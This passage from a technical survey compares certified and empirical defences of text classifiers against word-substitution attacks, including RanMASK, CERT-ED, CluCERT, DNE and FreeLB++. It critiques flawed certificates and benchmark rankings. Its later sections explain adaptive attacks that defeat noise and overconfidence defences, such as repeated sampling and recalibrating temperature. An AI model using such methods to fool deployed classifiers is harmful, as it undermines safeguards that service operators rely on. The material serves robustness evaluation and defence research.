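| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news item usually contains many clues to its topic, so a few visible words are enough to identify it. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, which is nearly always hidden at 90% masking.

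For sentiment classification, a certificate against arbitrary word changes isn't entirely desirable. Replacing one word turns "a good film" into "a bad film", and a correct classifier should then change its answer. A model with a large certified radius (the number of changes its certificate allows) on short reviews would have to ignore such changes.

### An estimate in place of a limit

RanMASK's certificates are slightly too generous. The condition that Zeng and colleagues use for certification is

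p − βΔ > 0.5,

where p is the right label's share of the votes and β is the share of correct votes among the variants in which at least one changed word is visible. Setting β to 1 is always safe, and the figures for the 100-word text above do so. RanMASK instead sets β to roughly p. Zeng and colleagues justify this by an experiment in which they picked the changed words at random and found that β was very close to p when there were enough of them.

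RanMASK's condition can certify a change that defeats the vote, because an attacker doesn't pick words at random. Suppose a 100-word review contains one decisive word, which is visible in 10% of the variants. The base model is right on all of these and on 53.3% of the others, so p is 0.58. RanMASK's condition gives 0.58 − 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.522, which is above 0.5, so it certifies one change. But if the attacker replaces the decisive word and the base model then misclassifies every variant that shows the replacement, the right label keeps 48% of the votes and loses.

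For the 100-word text, the estimate often adds one change to the certificate:

| Right label's share of the votes | Changes certified with β = 1 | Changes certified with β = p |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 |

A developer who wants a real guarantee should set β to 1 and accept the smaller number. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence that certified at most two changes on AG News, uses the same estimate. *RobustMask* (2025) extended masking and voting to models that rank texts by relevance.

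### Noise in place of words

CISS, the method from Zhao and colleagues, adds random noise to an encoding of the text instead of altering its words. A shallow convolutional network produces the encoding, and interval bounds limit how far any combination of listed swaps can move it. The bounds stay useful because they pass through only a few layers. CISS then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the encoding, and BERT classifies the noisy versions. The text gets a certificate if

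greatest possible shift of the encoding ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower confidence limit on the right label's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a vote share of 90% covers a shift of 1.28 and a share of 99% covers 2.33. Training penalises texts that miss this condition, so the encoder learns to place synonyms close together.

With the same synonym table for all methods and no limit on the number of swaps, CISS certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. SAFER certified 69.20% and 80.63%, and interval bounds on a convolutional network certified 68.60% and 83.81%. Attacking CISS with the search from ASCC left 78.29% accuracy on IMDB, so its true robustness there lies between 76.45% and 78.29%, apart from the small risk of sampling error. CISS still needs a list of synonyms, and because it depends on its own encoder,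 it can't certify a finished model from the outside.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, also add noise to word vectors, and aim to cover reordered, inserted and deleted words as well as synonyms. For synonyms, they use noise that makes close substitutes more likely than distant ones. They shuffle the words for reordering, use normally distributed noise for insertions, and set randomly chosen word vectors to zero for deletions. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

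Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) argue in *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS's certificates for insertions and deletions cover much less than they appear to. Text-CRS limits the total distance that words move, and for a model with room for n words this limit can't exceed n. Suppose a text fills all 40 places of a model's input and the attacker deletes the first word. The other 39 words each move by one place, and the empty place moves by 39 to the end, for a total of 78. This exceeds the maximum of 40, so the certificate doesn't protect the text against even one deletion at an arbitrary position. By the same arithmetic, a text that fills less than half of the input could still get a certificate, since deleting the first of 15 words gives a total of only 28.

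### CERT-ED counts insertions and deletions

A RanMASK certificate also assumes that the text keeps its length, so it no longer holds if an attacker inserts even one word. TextBugger can do this by putting a space inside a word. Huang and colleagues therefore certify robustness to changes measured by edit distance, the smallest number of replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one text into the other. Their method, CERT-ED, makes variants by deleting each word with a fixed probability. Random deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text, so it also protects against insertions and replacements.

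If the right label has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the certificate covers

r = log(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2) / log(deletion probability)

edits, rounded down. With a deletion probability of 0.9, a unanimous vote covers six edits, a 95% to 5% vote covers five, and a 90% to 10% vote covers four. These are the same numbers as for the 100-word text under RanMASK, but they include insertions and deletions and hold for a text of any length. If the attacker can only insert words, a 95% to 5% vote on the altered text covers 21 insertions.

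CERT-ED's results show which tasks suit this kind of proof. The base model was RoBERTa, and the table gives results for the best of three deletion rates on each dataset. LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news.

| Dataset | Average words | Undefended, clean | CERT-ED, clean | Edits certified for half the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
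| Spam emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

Film reviews and spam emails are about the same length, but CERT-ED certifies three times as many edits on spam and loses almost no clean accuracy. With 95% of the words deleted, it still classified 97.81% of the emails correctly and certified ten edits.

Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers, and find that CERT-ED covers up to 10^10 times as many as RanMASK on SatNews at the same accuracy. That factor amounts to only one or two edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text and reports gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median, which is about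 four or five edits by the same conversion.

### What a certificate costs

The methods also differ in confidence and in the number of times they run the model for each certificate:

| Method | Edits covered | Confidence | Model runs | Clean accuracy, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of listed swaps | 99% | 5,000 | BERT on IMDB: 91%, at least 87.35% |
| RanMASK | A few replaced words, of any kind | 95% | 6,000 | RoBERTa on AG News: about 94%, 91.1% |
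| CISS | Any number of listed swaps | 99.9% | 30,050 | BERT on IMDB: over 92%, at least 78.29% |
| CERT-ED | A few replaced, inserted or deleted words | 95% | 5,000 | RoBERTa on IMDB: 93.47%, 88.26% |

The two "at least" figures follow from the results under attack or certification, since a model can't be less accurate on clean text than in the worst case.

On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, CERT-ED took an average of 3.3 seconds to classify and certify an IMDB review, while RanMASK took 13.3 seconds. CERT-ED is faster because it deletes words, which gives the model shorter texts to process, while RanMASK hides words without shortening the text.

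Far fewer runs may be enough. With 100 unanimous votes instead of 5,000, one can still be 95% confident that the right label's true share is above 97%. For the 100-word text under RanMASK, this lowers the number of word changes certified from six to five. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss for models that combine images and text.

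### CluCERT and large language models

Since voting needs only a model's answers, it can in principle certify a large language model that a company offers only as an online service. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, released in December 2025, tried this with GPT-3.5, an old model even then. CluCERT processes each text as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the most important ones, up to a fixed number.
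2. It hides random positions in the shortened text and fills them with synonyms, mainly from WordNet. It repeats this to make 1,000 variants.
3. A BERT model converts the variants into vectors. CluCERT removes those that are too unlike the input, groups the rest by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 classifies the remaining variants, and CluCERT calculates the certified radius from the votes with a stated confidence of 95%.

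Filling the gaps matters because GPT-3.5, unlike BERT, wasn't trained on texts full of hidden words. An earlier method, SelfDenoise, used the language model itself to fill them. CluCERT looks up synonyms instead, which made processing about 6.8 times as fast.

Wang and colleagues compared the average radius on 2,000 texts from each of three datasets, including GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. All the methods worked on the shortened texts.

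| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain over SelfDenoise comes from the synonyms, and grouping adds about 0.1. In a separate test on Vicuna, an open language model, CluCERT had 91.0% clean accuracy on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News. That test compared only smoothed versions of the model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses from smoothing.

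The proof has several gaps, and the radii in the table are not reliable guarantees. CluCERT requires the right label's lead to exceed 2γΔ, where γ is the greatest chance that a visible change alters the prediction. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, γ is 1 if any visible change alters the prediction. Wang and colleagues replace γ with the right label's share of the votes, much as RanMASK does with β, so the limit on the damage oddly shrinks as the model becomes less certain.

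The proof also assumes that when the changed words are hidden, the original and the attacked text produce the same variant. This is true if the words that fill the gaps depend only on the visible words. But CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the attacker's word still influences the result. If the attacker has changed "charming" to "cute", CluCERT might fill the gap with "delightful" in the original and "pretty" in the attacked text. The variants then differ even though the changed word is hidden, so Δ no longer limits the number of votes that can change.

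Grouping creates another difficulty, because the theorem limits how much the vote over all variants can change, but CluCERT counts only the votes from the largest group. An attack may change which variants belong to that group, and the proof doesn't limit this effect. The statistical confidence limits also assume that the votes are independent, but they no longer are once the program has discarded some variants based on how they relate to the others.

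Even a flawless proof would apply only to the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text. Changing one word there could alter the language model's ranking and so replace several of the words CluCERT keeps with others. A proof for the full text would need either a limit on how much the ranking can change or a fixed rule for which positions to keep.

### What a Dirichlet ensemble would need

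DNE already classifies random variants of each text, so it may seem close to providing a certificate. Its 16 variants could be enough in the three-word example, because one can infer a vote share of at least 83% from a unanimous result, and only 77.1% is needed. DNE would also have to count votes instead of averaging probabilities, because the theorem applies only to vote shares.

The harder problem is overlap between the sets from which substitutes are drawn. SAFER draws from lists of words, and two lists can share most of their members, whereas DNE draws blends from the hull around each word. The hulls around "clever" and "crafty" may share several corners, but with 300-dimensional vectors they normally meet only along the face between those corners. A random blend almost never lands on that face, because every other word would need a weight of zero. The two words therefore have zero overlap,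 and under the theorem a single swap could change every vote.

One remedy is to add normally distributed noise to the blends, which spreads both sets of variants over the whole space so that they overlap. In 300 dimensions, however, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves each vector by about 17 units, which would obscure the differences between words if swaps typically move a vector by only 0.5. CISS avoids this by training an encoder to keep the effect of swaps small compared with the noise.

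The other remedy, adapted from SAFER, would be to give every word in a closed group of synonyms the same hull and Dirichlet settings. Swapping words within the group would then leave the distribution of blends unchanged, so DNE would need no further proof for those swaps. The groups would have to be small and accurate, because the classifier could no longer distinguish between their members.

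## Comparing defences under the same attacker

Readers can't rank DNE, ASCC, SAFER and FreeLB by the accuracies in their original papers, because each paper used its own model, attack and synonym lists. In a 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues therefore trained BERT with each of eleven defences and attacked every version in the same way. Most of the defences did far worse than in their original papers.

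### One model and three attacks

Each defended BERT model was tested against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 random test texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB. All the attacks had the same limits on candidate substitutes, words changed, similarity to the original text and queries to the model.

Defences that need a synonym list could not use the attacker's. They built their lists from ordinary GloVe vectors, while the attacks used counter-fitted vectors, except for BERT-Attack, which gets its substitutes from BERT. The three ensemble methods, DNE, SAFER and RanMASK, averaged the raw class scores of 100 variants of each text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. Counting votes instead would have made them look much stronger, because it hides small changes in confidence from the attacker.

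Three of the benchmark's authors also wrote the DNE paper, so a careless reimplementation probably doesn't explain DNE's low scores. But the benchmark's authors had a stake in the outcome, because three of them worked on RanMASK and their benchmark paper introduced FreeLB++, which ranked first.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
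|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
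| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ beats the next best defence by 12.9 points on AG News and 5.8 on IMDB, and no other defence has higher clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, RanMASK comes first with 49.5%, and FreeLB++ does slightly worse than ordinary FreeLB.

FreeLB++ is only 1.4 points ahead of SAFER on IMDB under BERT-Attack, although Li and colleagues write that it wins "by a large margin under all attackers". With 1,000 texts, the gap between two such defences has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

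The settings also favoured FreeLB++. Li and colleagues tuned its number of search steps for the highest accuracy under attack, but kept the older methods at the settings from their original papers, some of which had aimed mainly at clean accuracy. PGD's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 24.8% in the main comparison, but 45.2% in the experiment that removed its norm bound. Much of FreeLB++'s lead over the older vector-based methods therefore comes from searching further, which those methods could also do.

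Data augmentation needs a known attack to generate its training examples, so its 38.6% on AG News is not directly comparable with the scores of defences that lacked this advantage. On IMDB under BERT-Attack, it was only 1.6 points better than no defence.

### What the attacker's synonym list is worth

Li and colleagues also trained three defences with the attacker's synonym list and repeated the AG News test. The table shows accuracy under attack.

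| Defence | TextFooler, separate list | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextBugger, separate list | TextBugger, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Using the attacker's list raises the three defences' accuracy under attack by 7 to 16 points and lowers their clean accuracy by less than one point. They still don't beat FreeLB++, which uses no list and scored 51.5% under TextFooler and 55.9% under TextBugger, though SAFER comes within half a point of it under TextBugger.

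Although the lists were separate, 69.7% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's synonym sets contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

These figures measure the share of the defender's list that the attacker could use. A defender needs to know what share of the attacker's substitutes it has trained on, which can be much smaller. If the defender has eight synonyms for a word and the attacker has fifty, 73% of the defender's set is about six words, and the attacker's other 44 substitutes are new to the classifier.

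The separate list was also poor, because neighbours among ordinary GloVe vectors include many antonyms. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's list can still choose counter-fitted vectors or WordNet. DNE's drop from 44.9% to 28.7% therefore reflects both not knowing the attacker's list and using a bad one, and a developer with a better list might see a smaller drop.

### Why DNE's accuracy fell from 89% to 29%

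Zhou and colleagues reported 89.4% accuracy under attack for DNE on AG News, three times the benchmark's figure, but the two tests differed in nearly every way.

| | Original test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LSTM | BERT |
| Attack | GA | TextFooler |
| Substitutes per word | Up to 8 | Up to 50 |
| Defender's synonym list | Same as the attacker's | Different from the attacker's |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 11.9% | 19.1% |
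| Accuracy under attack, DNE | 89.4% | 28.7% |

The synonym list explains 16.2 points of the difference, since DNE rose to 44.9% when it had the attacker's list. The limits on the attacker's budget can't explain the rest, because capping changed words and queries weakens an attack and would by itself raise accuracy in the benchmark. Allowing more substitutes would lower it, because an attacker with fifty options per word has far more combinations to try than one with eight.

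GA did more damage to the undefended LSTM than TextFooler did to the undefended BERT, so it wasn't a weak attack in general. But its substitutes came from the same small sets of words that DNE had blended in training. TextFooler's fifty candidates include many words outside those sets of eight, and the classifier may never have been trained on anything like them.

The change of model probably matters less than the change of attack. Zhou and colleagues tested DNE with BERT only on SNLI, where its accuracy under GA was 62.7%, compared with 71.5% and 74.6% for two smaller networks. ASCC gives clearer evidence because its original evaluation included BERT on IMDB, as the benchmark did. Its accuracy was 70.2% under GA with a shared list and 19.4% in the benchmark, a drop of about 51 points.

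The high figures originally reported for ASCC seem to hold under the original conditions. Bouri and Saoud list ASCC at 74.0% to 76.8% on IMDB for convolutional and LSTM networks under three attacks, with synonym sets of eight neighbours. Dong and colleagues had reported 76.2% to 79.0% for similar networks. ASCC is among the best defences on small networks when the synonym sets are small and known, but among the worst on BERT when they are unknown.

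SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB was 87.35%, but its accuracy under TextFooler in the benchmark was 39.5%. The benchmark result doesn't refute the certificate, because the attacker used words that the certificate didn't cover, and the classifier in the benchmark averaged the scores of 16 variants instead of counting the votes of 5,000.

### Whether the ranking held in 2025 and 2026

In the paper that introduced PURE, Wang and colleagues retested six of the benchmark's defences, also on BERT. They used complete test sets, mostly of short texts, and the attacks' default settings instead of the benchmark's limits. The table shows accuracy under attack for three of the six, and how much DNE reduced clean accuracy.

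| Dataset | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, TA-VAT | TextFooler, DNE | TextFooler, SAFER | TextBugger, no defence | TextBugger, DNE | Clean accuracy lost with DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3% | 12.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 5.4 points |
| SUBJ | 25.3% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 32.9% | 63.2% | 59.5% | 1.6 points |
| CR | 4.0% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 3.5 points |
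| MR | 5.4% | 11.8% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 24.9% | 14.7% | 3.2 points |
| MRPC | 2.3% | 8.7% | 22.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 11.4 points |
| SICK | 20.8% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% | 19.4% | 4.8 points |

The defences ranked differently than in 2021. SAFER beat DNE under TextFooler on both datasets in 2021, but DNE beat SAFER on five of the six here. FreeLB also beat PGD on both earlier datasets, but did worse than PGD on five of the six here.

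DNE's results also depend heavily on the attack. Under TextBugger, it did worse than an undefended BERT on every dataset except MRPC. DNE's loss of clean accuracy explains most of the gap on SST-2 but less than a third of it on MR. TextBugger's misspellings, which lie outside DNE's hulls, may account for some of the rest.

The retest did support one broad finding from 2021, that changing word vectors without a synonym list usually worked better than training on synonyms. Under TextFooler, TA-VAT or PGD came first among the six retested methods on every dataset except MRPC, where DNE led but lost 11.4 points of clean accuracy.

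Small differences in these comparisons mean little. The earlier benchmark by Wang and Lin, who also worked on PURE, reports 8.7% for PGD on SST-2 under TextFooler, while the PURE paper reports 12.6%. Both used BERT and the full test set. In the PURE paper, PGD, TA-VAT, FreeLB and DNE are within two points of each other on SST-2, so retraining them could easily change their order.

Neither comparison included FreeLB++, but Wang and Lin tested something close to it. They ran FreeLB with five steps of length 0.03 and a norm bound of 1. Even with its random start, this search can move the word vectors by only about 0.2, so the bound has no effect. Their version is therefore FreeLB++ with five steps instead of the thirty that worked best on AG News. Its small gains suggest that removing the bound isn't enough without a longer search, but they don't show how well thirty steps would work on short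 sentences.

The best method in Wang and Lin's benchmark was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by 10 during training. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 41.6%, while the best vector-based method reached 10.7%. It also reached 41.6% on MRPC. Their own variant of temperature scaling scored one to three points higher on BERT, although with two classes its temperature differs from 10 by at most 0.35.

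The gains from temperature scaling need a tougher test. Dividing the scores during training leads the network to produce larger ones, so if the finished classifier skips the division, its confidence may hardly change when a word changes. TextFooler uses these changes in confidence to find its swaps. The PURE paper leaves temperature scaling out of its comparison, although PURE's 30.4% on SST-2 is well below the figure Wang and Lin had reported for temperature scaling.

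Some later comparison tables mostly repeat old results. For BERT on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud reprint most of the 2021 figures next to results for newer methods tested on 500 texts. They also list SAFER at 9.5% instead of the benchmark's 39.5%, a figure that would make it worse than no defence. The June 2026 paper *S-GBT* tests only small networks. Its figures for the older defences are identical to those in Bouri and Saoud's 2025 paper, so it adds no new evidence about how those defences rank.

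### The cost of training and prediction

The next table gives training times relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues measured them for BERT on MRPC, except for the two FreeLB++ figures, which are extrapolations. Ordinary fine-tuning makes one pass through the network per update. FreeLB with five steps makes five passes and takes 2.6 times as long, so each extra pass adds about 0.4 times the ordinary training time. The last column shows how many times the model ran for each prediction in the 2021 benchmark.

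| Defence | Training time | Model runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| SAFER | 1.1 | 16 or 100 |
| TA-VAT | 1.6 | 1 |
| DNE | 2.5 | 16 or 100 |
| FreeLB, five steps | 2.6 | 1 |
| PGD, five steps | 3.3 | 1 |
| InfoBERT | 3.8 | 1 |
| FreeLB++, ten steps (IMDB) | about 5 | 1 |
| FreeLB++, thirty steps (AG News) | about 13 | 1 |

The training times are only a rough guide. Wang and Lin measured 10.2 for PGD on the same dataset and the same type of graphics card, using RoBERTa, a model of similar size. The figures for DNE and SAFER also exclude the time needed to prepare their synonym lists.

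The timing table in the PURE paper also lists each method's robustness gain, but the entries for DNE and SAFER appear to be swapped. The table shows a large gain for SAFER and almost none for DNE, while the paper's main results on MRPC show the reverse.

FreeLB++ takes the most computation to train of these methods, but SAFER and DNE have to classify many variants of a text each time they make a prediction. DNE's predictions took only three times as long as usual, presumably because a graphics card can process several variants at once. Wang and colleagues measured no slowdown for SAFER, which is hard to reconcile with classifying at least 16 variants of each text.

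Testing ensembles also takes a lot of computation. TextFooler made an average of 583 queries per AG News item against RanMASK, and each query required 100 model runs. Attacking 1,000 items therefore took about 58 million runs, compared with 419,000 for FreeLB++.

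## Testing whether a robustness gain is real

A defence can raise accuracy under attack by removing adversarial examples, the altered texts that a model misclassifies, or by only making them harder to find. Researchers call the second effect gradient masking, because attacks on image classifiers follow gradients. Most attacks on text follow confidence scores instead, but a defence can hide those too. A model with masked scores looks robust until someone attacks it in a different way, so the best test is an adaptive attack, one designed with the specific defence in mind.

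### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

Ensembles such as SAFER, RanMASK and DNE can average the raw class scores of their variants or count one vote per variant, and the choice greatly affects how robust they look. Suppose swapping "clever" for "crafty" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.98 to 0.80 on each of 100 variants. If the ensemble averages the scores, an attacker sees the drop and keeps the swap. If it counts votes, all 100 variants still vote "positive" and the score stays at 100%. A typical score-based attack skips a word when no substitute lowers the score, so it would leave "clever" unchanged, even if two more such swaps would have changed the ensemble's prediction.

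Li and colleagues compared the two rules on AG News without changing the base models. The table shows accuracy under the TextFooler attack, which reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 19.1%.

| Ensemble | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting adds 46.8 points for SAFER and leaves its clean accuracy at 94.3%. It adds only 10 points for RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden, probably because such different variants rarely agree. When the vote is already split, a damaging swap still changes a few votes, so the attacker can tell which swaps help. The TextBugger column in Li and colleagues' results mixes two attacks, since its figures for undefended BERT and for RanMASK with 90% hidden match the BERT-Attack results in their main comparison.

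A company can still deploy the voting version and return only labels, and the certificates for SAFER and RanMASK apply to voting. But an attacker can succeed without the scores. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) use their own model to learn a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position in the text. They then sample texts from these probabilities and submit them to the target until its label changes. They report that this matches or beats attacks that need scores.

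Adversarial examples also carry over from one model to another. Hou and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2, then tested the texts altered against each model on the other two. Texts altered by TextGrad fooled the other models 50% to 65% of the time, and those altered by TextFooler did so 21% to 38% of the time.

A fair test of a voting ensemble would run it on the texts that fool the averaging version. The published comparison attacks each version separately, so it doesn't show how many of those texts would also fool the voting version. Until someone runs that test, 78.6% is best read as SAFER's accuracy under an attack that gets no useful feedback on its word substitutions.

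### Random noise and repeated sampling

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvFooler, a method designed to confuse attackers. It adds a little normally distributed noise inside each layer of a trained model every time the model classifies a text. The noise seldom changes the label, but it shifts the scores enough for an attacker to misjudge which words matter. AdvFooler needs no training and slowed predictions by only 2.6% in a test where SAFER and RanMASK took over 23 times as long as an ordinary BERT.

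An attacker can counter noise in the scores by submitting each text several times and averaging the results. In the attack on the invented film review, deleting "charming" lowered the confidence to 0.87 and deleting "clever" lowered it to 0.90. If noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.05, an attacker who takes one reading per word ranks these two words in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 25 readings per word cuts the standard deviation to 0.01 and the chance of error to about 2%, but takes 25 times as many queries.

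Hoang and colleagues prove that when the noise is small, a word's measured influence stays centred on its original value, so averaging the measurements recovers that value. They say they did not consider an attacker who averages, but an appendix to their paper tests one. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack.

| Model and attack | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
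|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ordinary attack | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, repeated sampling, same query limit | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, repeated sampling, ten times the limit | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

(The appendix gives 40.7% for the ordinary TextFooler attack on IMDB, but that is the BERT-Attack figure from the main results, where TextFooler has 49.1%.)

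Repeated sampling makes the attack much weaker if the query limit stays the same, because the attack runs out of queries before it has altered enough words. A developer who tested only this setting would wrongly conclude that AdvFooler withstands adaptive attacks. When the limit is raised tenfold, to about 22,000 queries for an average AG News item, AdvFooler's gain over an undefended BERT on that dataset shrinks from 13.3 points to 4.2 under TextFooler. That many queries might alert an online service, but an attacker with a copy of the model can run them unnoticed.

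On IMDB, 29 points of the gain remain. The noise may make the classifier truly more robust on long reviews, or ten times the queries may still be too few, since each word in a 200-word review has a smaller effect that is harder to distinguish from the noise. Raising the query limit further until accuracy stops falling would show which explanation is right.

An attacker with the model's parameters can also switch off the noise, find altered texts that fool the model, and try them on the noisy version. Hoang and colleagues did this with HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. On AG News, AdvFooler's accuracy was 60.8% when HotFlip attacked the noisy model and 48.3% when it attacked the model with the noise off. An undefended BERT's accuracy was 37.7%.

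Noise can also make an attack look more successful than it is. A random draw may produce a wrong label for a text that the model usually gets right, and the attack then stops and records a success. To avoid counting such cases, Hoang and colleagues resubmitted texts from some of their attacks five times and took the most frequent label.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSMI, which adds noise to the hidden layers, masks the words that most affect the loss, and decides by majority vote. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.9% to 56.4%. Moon and colleagues argue that attackers find it harder to find the direction of a random network's decision boundary. That may well be true, but a harder search doesn't mean there are fewer adversarial examples. All three attacks in their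 main tests (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE) rely on the model's scores, so those tests can't show how much of the gain is real. PURE needs the same scrutiny because part of its robustness also depended on random numbers.

### How extreme confidence hides the signal

A model can hide its scores without votes or noise if it is far too sure, or far too unsure, of every answer. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this by changing the temperature, a number T that divides the raw class scores before the softmax:

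p(y) = exp(s_y / T) / (sum of exp(s_c / T) over all classes c).

Suppose a two-class model gives a review raw scores of 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and a word swap lowers the "positive" score to 3.

| Temperature | Confidence before the swap | Confidence after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.100% | 50.075% |

At T = 0.1 the two values differ by less than one part in a trillion, so both round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point and the attacker sees no change. The label is the same at every temperature because temperature doesn't change which score is larger.

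Raina and colleagues applied a low temperature to DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes (MR), a set of short film reviews. This made the model overconfident but did not change the label it gave any text, so its adversarial examples stayed exactly the same. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. On AG News, the same change raised accuracy from 31.63% to 84.79%. A very high temperature had less effect on Rotten Tomatoes, raising accuracy to only 20.98%.

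When there are two classes, rounding probably causes most of the change in the attacker's word ranking. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, and always rises with it. Without rounding, an attacker who ranks words by the drop in confidence would get the same order at any temperature, so the rank correlation between the orders at two temperatures would be 1. Raina and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

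### Overconfidence by accident

Developers can produce the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it while testing an adversarial training method from image recognition, and traced it to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every training step. Texts that the model already classifies correctly then presumably keep pushing the scores apart as much as difficult ones do. Even when added to ordinary training, normalisation raised the average confidence on texts altered by PWWS from 86.04% to 99.93%.

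The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. In the last column, the attacker corrects the confidence before searching.

| Training | Without normalisation | With normalisation | With normalisation, confidence corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD | 19.92% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| ASCC | 15.13% | 54.32% | 15.13% |

With normalisation, all three models seem to triple or nearly triple their robustness, and the correction removes almost all of the gain. The last ASCC figure needs some caution because it is identical to the figure for ASCC without normalisation. The clean accuracy and the results under the other three attacks also match. Separately trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other. The PGD row shows the same drop and does not have this problem.

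### Two ways to recalibrate

The first method is ordinary calibration. The attacker collects texts with known labels and finds the temperature that minimises the average of −log p(right label) on them. This requires only unaltered texts, so it looks harmless to a service that watches for attacks. In the second method, the attacker searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. The attacker tries a temperature, runs a complete attack on validation texts, measures the accuracy, and uses the result to choose the next temperature. This takes much longer and requires many suspiciously similar queries.

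In both cases, the attacker uses the rescaled scores only to search for altered texts, then submits those texts to the original model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, because the temperature never changes the predicted label.

Calibration was enough for the overconfident DeBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.35% to 17.82%, the same as the unscaled model's. Calibration failed on the underconfident version, leaving its average confidence at 50.00004%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 20.98% to 21.89%, and only the second method brought it down to 17.82%. An evaluator should therefore check the confidence after recalibrating. Trying every power of ten over a wide range takes little compute and can find a temperature that works.

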